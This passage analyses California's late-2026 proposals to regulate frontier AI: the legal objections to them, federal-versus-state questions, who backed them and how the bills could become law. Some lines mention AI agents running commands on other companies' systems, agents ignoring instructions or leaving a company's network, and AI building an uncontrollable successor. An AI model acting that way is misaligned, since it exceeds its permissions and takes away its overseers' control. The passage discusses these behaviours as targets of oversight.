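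In 2023, the Supreme Court made their argument harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, and nearly all the pork its residents ate came from other states. Farmers in Iowa had to change their barns or lose customers in California. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it has large effects in other states.

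How well the November proposals would survive depends on what the state tries to control:

- If a San Francisco company trains a model in San Francisco, California is regulating work within its own borders. An RSI limit or an embedded verifier would be on fairly safe ground there.
- If a Texas company sells access to Californians, California can probably set conditions for those sales, as it did for pork.
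- If California ordered the Texas company to stop serving customers in Ohio, the order would be much more vulnerable.

California may not be able to regulate a company's business in other states just because the company has its headquarters in California, either. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a California law that required art sellers to pay artists a royalty on resales. The law applied to Californian sellers even when the sale took place in another state, and the court held that California could not regulate those sales. OpenAI could cite that case to challenge a California order to stop running a model in Texas for customers in Ohio. California would reply that a model sold elsewhere could still endanger Californians, for example by attacking a hospital in the state from the Texas data centre. No court has decided a case like that.

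### Compelled speech and fair hearings

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually accept rules that require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as the ingredients in food. They are more suspicious when a state requires a company to express opinions on a disputed subject.

California lost two such cases in the same appeals court in 2024. The court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material. The state has done better so far with a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI challenged that law as compelled speech, but in March 2026 a federal judge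 refused to suspend it while the case continued.

An incident report is therefore easier to defend than a risk assessment, because it states facts, such as "Our agents ran commands on 41 of another company's systems between 11 and 13 July". A risk assessment involves judgement, for example in explaining why a model is unlikely to help terrorists, although it still concerns the safety of the company's own product rather than its views on public debate. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by asking mainly for test results, methods and dates.

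Open models raise a different free-speech question. Federal courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, so a developer might argue that an order to delay publishing a model's weights is a prior restraint on speech. The state could respond that the order restricts what the model does, not what it expresses.

Due process normally requires the government to give a company notice and a hearing before taking something valuable from it, except in emergencies. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors close a dangerous surface mine immediately, partly because the operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A shutdown order for an AI model could work the same way. Courts would probably reject a law that let an official stop a model for months without a hearing, or whenever it seemed "dangerous" in some undefined sense.

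Some of these objections would disappear if Congress passed the same rules:

| Objection | If California passes the rule | If Congress passes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| It burdens interstate commerce | Serious for orders that reach into other states | Disappears, because Congress has power over that commerce |
| Federal law preempts it | Depends on what Congress enacts | Disappears |
| It compels speech | Serious for opinions about risk | Remains |
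| It denies the company a fair hearing | Depends on the procedure | Remains, and depends on the procedure |

A well-drafted federal floor could also give states a legal advantage that Newsom has not emphasised. Congress can permit states to regulate in ways that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too heavily, as it did for insurance in 1945. If a federal AI law clearly allowed states to set stricter rules, California could defend its own much more easily.

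A federal law could create a new difficulty, because courts have long objected when Congress hands government power to private bodies. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications programme that relied on a private administrator, partly because a federal agency kept final authority. A federal law should therefore be able to let an IVO check compliance with government standards, but it would invite a lawsuit if it let the IVO's own opinion decide whether a model could be sold.

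### What a federal version would have to add

Congress could not copy SB 53 into federal law unchanged, because incident reports under SB 53 go to Cal OES, a state agency, and the Constitution does not let Congress order state officials to administer a federal programme. A federal law would need its own office, with technical staff available at night who can recognise when two companies are reporting the same attack. The FRONTIER Act would give the task to an under secretary. Congress could also pay willing states to help.

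A federal body would need to approve IVOs, as California's Government Operations Agency will under SB 813. Congress would also have to decide what to do with IVOs that California had already approved. If the agency publishes its criteria in May 2027 and Congress passes a law a year later, some IVOs may already be working inside companies. Making them all reapply could interrupt their work for months, so a federal law should accept California's approvals for a year or two.

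The federal government can also supply things that no state can, of which secret information may be the most useful in everyday work. If a verifier asks a model how to build a nuclear weapon and gets a detailed answer, only someone who knows how such weapons work can judge whether it is right, and federal law restricts that knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on a tool to recognise dangerous nuclear questions. Intelligence agencies may also know that a foreign group is trying to steal a particular company's model. They can share some of this with state officials who have security clearances, but they decide how much.

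OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) bases its case for a federal framework largely on national security, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing before most of the year's incidents, also thought the case for federal regulation was strongest on national security. It considered model development a national industry in which the federal government was building unique expertise, though it saw value in letting states experiment with transparency rules for a while.

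California also cannot make a binding agreement with another country without Congress's consent. This matters little for incident reporting, which is useful even if China does nothing similar. The cap on recursive self-improvement (RSI) needs federal action more than the other proposals do, but a federal law would be only a first step because it would not bind foreign rivals.

### The patchwork objection and state experiments

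The usual argument against state AI laws is that they produce a patchwork. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, states have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted about 150. Londono (2026) writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law must unify the rules and preempt state laws, because patchworks in other digital fields have been costly, confusing and self-defeating. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, economist Patrick McLaughlin calls the patchwork the "50-state tollbooth problem," after the many tolls that slowed ships on the medieval Rhine.

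The frontier laws passed so far put little extra burden on developers, because three states use the same thresholds and a developer can send much the same documents to each. The burden would become serious if each state copied the November report on its own. If ten states each sent a team of six verifiers into a laboratory, the laboratory would have 60 people asking for access and explanations, and there are too few qualified evaluators for that. Running different tests for the same danger would also be wasteful.

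But some opponents of a patchwork of state laws want light regulation as well as uniform rules. The Free State Foundation wants a federal framework that replaces state laws and avoids "heavy-handed regulation." In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono also hopes for light rules, and points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto. If Congress enacted Newsom's entire plan and preempted state laws, the patchwork would be gone, but these critics would probably like the result less.

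A counterargument is that states can test ideas before Congress applies them nationwide. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California as the test bed for frontier model governance without federal action. According to Government Technology, the state's experts argued in June 2025, while Congress was debating the moratorium, that careful state policies could protect consumers and still leave room for comparable federal protection.

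Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, told Reason that a policy stops being an experiment "once the fumes escape the hood". He has a point, because if companies apply California's rules everywhere, people in other states live with the drawbacks without having voted for the rules. It also becomes hard to tell what the rules achieved, since no comparable group of companies operates without them.

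The states can still learn from differences in how they enforce similar rules. Illinois will require developers to hire their own auditors starting in 2028. If California assigned verifiers to the same companies, both states would be checking developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the same year. If the assigned verifiers kept finding serious faults that the hired auditors had missed, Congress would know to copy California's system. A ten-year moratorium would have prevented that comparison.

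But waiting for states to agree can take a long time. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. Every state had such a law by 2018, but the deadlines and definitions differed, and Congress has still not passed a general law to replace them.

Congress can take different approaches to different parts of Newsom's proposal. A federal minimum that states can exceed suits disclosure and incident reporting, where a stricter state rule adds a little paperwork for companies and may reveal something useful. John Bailey's report for AEI supports starting with these requirements, because mandatory transparency can keep up with changes in the technology better than detailed rules can. Shutdown orders need a single authority. If California allowed a model back online on Friday and Illinois kept it suspended until Monday, a hospital chain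 operating in both states would not know which software its staff could use over the weekend.

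## Who supported the proposal, who objected, and how it could become law

Congress has no working Californian system to copy yet, because most of the November report still needs a state law. On 19 November, the day after the release, Newsom's office published a collection of favourable statements. The Governor of California included these:

| Who | Role | What they praised | What they wanted next |
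|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Shooster | Executive director of Citizen Safe AI | The recommendations as a whole | Newsom to get them into law |
| Jason Wolfe | None given | "Many of the ideas" | Urgent action |
| Charlie Bullock | Senior policy director at LawAI | Verification, incident reporting, the shutdown advice and limits on RSI | Careful drafting of the reporting rules |
| AVERI | Nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI | State minimum standards with independent checks, and a research spending test | A special session or use of existing powers |
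| Andrew Freedman | Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813 | The endorsement of IVOs | Mandatory IVOs in the states and nationally |
| Thomas Woodside | Co-founder of the Secure AI Project | Embedded evaluators, emergency orders and minimum standards | Immediate action by Newsom and the legislature |
| Xavier Becerra | Governor-elect | A "starting point" | Legislation from January |

The office chose these statements, so they do not show how widely people support the plan. Several come from groups that were already campaigning for such measures, including AVERI, Fathom and the Secure AI Project, which now sponsors a bill to limit RSI. These groups know the practical problems of auditing better than most people, but they were unlikely to object that audits cost too much.

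Wolfe's support is the hardest to interpret. In 2025 he worked at OpenAI on the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. If he was still there in November, he was supporting rules that would bind his own employer. But he wrote that he "personally" supported the ideas, so he was not speaking for OpenAI. He also backed all the ideas mentioned by "Sneha", probably Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. The office did not reproduce her post, so readers can't tell which proposals he meant.

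Bullock's comments are the most specific. After what he called a quick first read, he said the incident reporting section was very close to what he would have recommended, but warned that a lot depends on the details of the legislative text. For example, a duty to report "loss of control" could cover every agent that ignores an instruction, or only agents that leave the company's network. The broader definition might produce thousands of times as many reports.

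Freedman and AVERI both welcomed independent verification but may want different versions of it. AVERI highlighted the combination of government standards and independent checks. Freedman called the report a "full-throated endorsement of IVOs" and congratulated Gillian Hadfield, the adviser who had long argued for licensed private regulators. Fathom likes the FRONTIER Act's approach, under which competing verifiers work out what is adequate. If a California bill let officials prescribe every test, AVERI might be satisfied, but Fathom might find that the verifiers had too little left to decide.

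### AI companies and trade groups

Companies' positions on earlier measures give some idea of which parts of the proposal they would oppose. The largest developers will probably accept broader incident reporting more readily than in 2025, since OpenAI has asked for a stronger SB 53.

The shutdown power will probably be harder to win support for. Moses, who wants stronger state rules, found that AI labs tend to oppose any government power to shut down their models. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have required the government to persuade a judge before shutting one down. Moses still expected California to pass some version of the shutdown power without more campaigning, and thought a well-written law on safety requirements could very likely win the labs' support.

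Trade groups have been less accommodating. BSA opposed SB 813 even though the bill's audits are voluntary, and the groups that objected to a 15-day deadline for incident reports will presumably object more strongly to a 48-hour one.

Opponents also argue that rules in California would help China win the race to develop AI. Newsom rejected this argument at a Politico event in San Francisco on 1 December. "It's always, what about China? Which is bullshit," he said, according to McCormick. He argued that China understands regulation, and that rules help an industry by creating trust.

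China does regulate AI, and since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment. But those rules mostly govern what chatbots may say, so a Chinese laboratory could obey them while doing research that California had paused. Newsom's reply is more convincing for incident reports and audits, which should slow a company only slightly, than for a limit on RSI. He also told the audience that California was "the only game in town" on regulation, but Illinois has already passed a law requiring annual audits, which California does not require.

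### Unions and civil rights groups

Unions and civil rights groups have mostly focused on other uses of AI, such as software that helps employers decide whom to hire or fire. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, a union-backed bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Johnson reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed other AI bills to protect workers and children.

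The November report would not settle those disputes, because its main measures concern catastrophes and loss of control. An emergency shutdown order, for example, would not help a warehouse worker fired by an algorithm. The report also proposes whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, which is closer to what unions usually ask for, but this would help people who work on AI rather than the much larger number whose work is managed by it.

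### Congress and the White House

Some members of Congress were also pursuing AI safety legislation. On 19 November, the day after Newsom's release, Democrat Sara Jacobs of California, Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah and Democrat Don Beyer of Virginia published an outline for a broad AI safety law (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Three offices from two parties are unlikely to have agreed on an outline overnight, so they probably developed it separately from California's proposal rather than in response to it.

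In July, Democratic Congressman Ted Lieu had already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which proposed a shutdown power, with Republican Nathaniel Moran. Newsom's idea is therefore not purely Democratic, although a Republican who accepts a federal shutdown power may still object to a Californian one.

Others in Congress want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The November report would let companies keep developing more capable models under supervision and would limit only research in which AI designs its own successors.

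The plan conflicts with the Trump administration's preference for voluntary commitments and a single national approach. Moses expects the federal government to resist any binding safety requirement in California. At the Politico event, Newsom complained that Washington was too focused on blocking states and criticised David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, by name.

### Campaigners who want a slowdown

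Some people who worry about AI object instead that safety standards address the wrong problem. Raemon, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued this in a comment on Moses's overview of California politics, which Moses posted the day before the release. Raemon expects the next few AI models to be safe enough in themselves but sees danger in what they will lead to, and so wants the state to slow down training and delay the point when AI starts improving very quickly. On this view, a model could pass every test in a state standard and still help build a successor that nobody can control.

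Raemon would welcome safety requirements that happened to slow training, but expects them to be "more like a speedbump than a real delay". Two weeks later Newsom recommended his emergency brake to the Politico audience in almost the same words, saying it would "create a speed bump of sorts". Although they expect similar effects from such a measure, they disagree about whether it is enough.

The cap on RSI is the part of the November report closest to what Raemon wants, though how close depends on where the cap is set. If a lab devotes 20 percent of its computing power to automated research, a cap of 25 percent would change nothing, while a cap of 5 percent might delay its next model by months.

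### What Becerra has promised

Becerra came to the plan late, and he will have more influence over it than any of its other supporters. On 18 September, the day Newsom signed his order, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety or to two requirements Newsom called for that day, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

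Two months later, Becerra had won the election and was promising to move quickly with the legislature. In the statement the Governor of California published, Becerra said the state had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet its strongest, and that this would begin to change in January. He said he wanted the law to include robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

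None of those four is a cap on RSI. The cap is the most contested of the main proposals, and a new governor who intended to fight for it would have had good reason to mention it, so Becerra may not sign it. He may just have kept his statement short, though, and he did say he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to".

A federal lawsuit is unlikely to deter Becerra, because he sued the federal government more than 100 times as California's attorney general during Trump's first term.

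### The bills of December 2026

Lawmakers introduced the first AI bills on 7 December, the day the new legislature was sworn in. Newsom had not named the four lawmakers who drafted bills based on the November report, but *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) points to bills that Senators Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney had proposed.

Senator Josh Becker announced a "pacing" bill on 20 October, four weeks before the agency finished its work, so his Keeping Human Control of AI Act is not simply the report in legal language. He promoted the bill again on 4 December, in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, as a way to keep safety in step with innovation.

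Besides the cap on computing power for RSI, the bill would let Cal OES require developers to devote a percentage of their computing power to reducing risks, according to Focal News. The state could work with companies on alternatives before intervening. That may produce more practical limits, but it would also let companies negotiate for months while their research continues.

The bill's sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In California, a sponsor is usually the person or group that proposed a bill or helped draft it, though only a legislator can introduce one. Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass anything similar, Focal News reports. He also sees the bill as a way to address the problems behind his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI might use his support against him in court by arguing that the state would not need a new law if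 existing ones already covered its conduct. Bonta can answer that the lawsuit is about past harm, while the bill would limit future research.

Besides the pause on recursive self-improvement, Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed making the voluntary evaluations under his SB 813 compulsory, with continuous oversight by the outside evaluators the law created. When Newsom signed SB 813 in September, McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so.

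Lawmakers described a package that would also create safety standards and ensure that developers have emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The package is presumably McNerney's, since it includes the temporary moratorium. However, shutdown plans cover only the developers' part of what the agency recommended, and it is unclear which bill, if any, will contain the 48-hour deadline for incident reports.

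All these measures could change a great deal before anyone votes on them. SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it reached Newsom, and SB 813 lost its standards commission. Becker's bill is at particular risk because the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided. The appropriations committees decide on many expensive bills in a single hearing, usually without public debate, and can easily drop one that lacks a convincing cost estimate.

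The bills also have few specialists to defend them. Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety in California's legislature and the groups around it. Dividing their time equally among four bills would leave each with fewer than four people to draft amendments, brief legislators and answer the industry's lobbyists.

### How soon each route could produce a law

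California's constitution makes it very hard for Newsom to sign any of these bills himself. In a regular session, neither house may hear or act on a new bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three quarters of the members agree to waive the wait. Without a waiver, a bill introduced on 7 December must wait until 7 January, three days after Becerra takes office.

Supporters could make the proposal law in several ways, which differ mainly in the votes they need and when the law would take effect. The 2027 dates are estimates.

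| Route | Votes needed in each house | When it could take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | Majority | 1 January 2028 |
| Urgency bill | Two thirds | On signature, perhaps in spring 2027 |
| Ordinary bill in a special session | Majority | 91st day after the session ends, perhaps July 2027 |
| Bill attached to the state budget | Majority | On signature, around the end of June 2027 |
| Executive order | None | Immediately, but mainly for state agencies |

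An ordinary bill would be the easiest to pass but would take the longest to go into effect. Even if Becerra signed one in May 2027, companies would not have to comply until the following January. By then, OpenAI or Anthropic might have released several more generations of models.

An urgency bill avoids that wait but needs 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. After the 2024 election, Democrats held 60 Assembly seats and 30 Senate seats. If their majorities are still about that size and every Republican votes no, opponents could stop an urgency bill by winning over seven Democrats in the Assembly or four in the Senate. They would need ten Democratic senators to stop an ordinary bill there.

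The constitution also bars urgency laws from creating an office or changing the duties of an existing one. If an urgency bill gave the director of Cal OES the power to shut down models, a company could challenge it on that ground. Lawmakers might be safer putting the reporting rules in an urgency bill and the shutdown power in an ordinary one.

AVERI's special session would let the legislature start without the 31-day wait. Only the governor can call one, and lawmakers may then legislate only on the subjects the governor names. Newsom could still call one before he leaves office, but Wolffe thinks Becerra is more likely to make the decision. Becerra's spokesperson did not immediately respond when Wolffe asked for comment.

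A law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, not immediately as Wolffe writes, unless it is an urgency law passed with two thirds of the votes. In November 2024 Newsom called a special session to fund lawsuits against the incoming Trump administration, and he signed the resulting bills three months later. If Becerra called one on his first day and it took as long, he could sign an AI bill in early April, and it would take effect in early July. That is half a year sooner than an ordinary bill would, though rules for frontier AI are much more complicated than funding for lawsuits.

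Legislators could also act by summer through the state budget. They have to pass it by 15 June, and bills that carry out parts of it need only a majority and take effect at once. Such a bill must contain some spending, which would be simple to arrange because Cal OES will need staff to read incident reports. But lawmakers often pass these bills with little public discussion, and a new power to switch off a company's main product deserves a proper hearing.

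AVERI also suggested using existing powers, which would be the quickest route but could do the least. The order Newsom planned for December would only prepare state agencies to "hit the ground running" once a bill passed. He bristled when asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration with it. A governor can also make outside verification a condition of selling AI to the state. But an order cannot make every developer accept a verifier, and Becerra could cancel it on his first day in office.

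A faster law would speed up some measures more than others. A 48-hour reporting deadline could begin the day after the governor signed it, since Cal OES already receives incident reports. Mandatory verification would take longer, because the state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for approving IVOs and then has to review the applications. Even with an urgency bill in April, few verifiers would be ready to start before the autumn.

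One of the agency's smaller recommendations, a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund the public computing project CalCompute, may need a two-thirds vote whatever route it takes. California requires that margin for new taxes, and it treats most state charges as taxes unless they pay for something like a service or the cost of regulation. The surcharge would probably count as a tax because the money would not pay for auditing. Lawmakers could drop it without weakening the safety measures.

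Companies could use a referendum to delay a law even after it passed. Opponents of a new California law have 90 days to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes in the last election for governor. If they succeed, the law is suspended until voters decide whether to keep it. The oil industry did this to a 2022 law that restricted drilling near homes and schools, which kept it from taking effect until 2024. If Becerra signed an AI law in October 2027, a successful petition could suspend it until the election of November 2028. Urgency laws are exempt from referendums, so getting the extra votes to pass one would prevent this delay as well as let the law take effect sooner.
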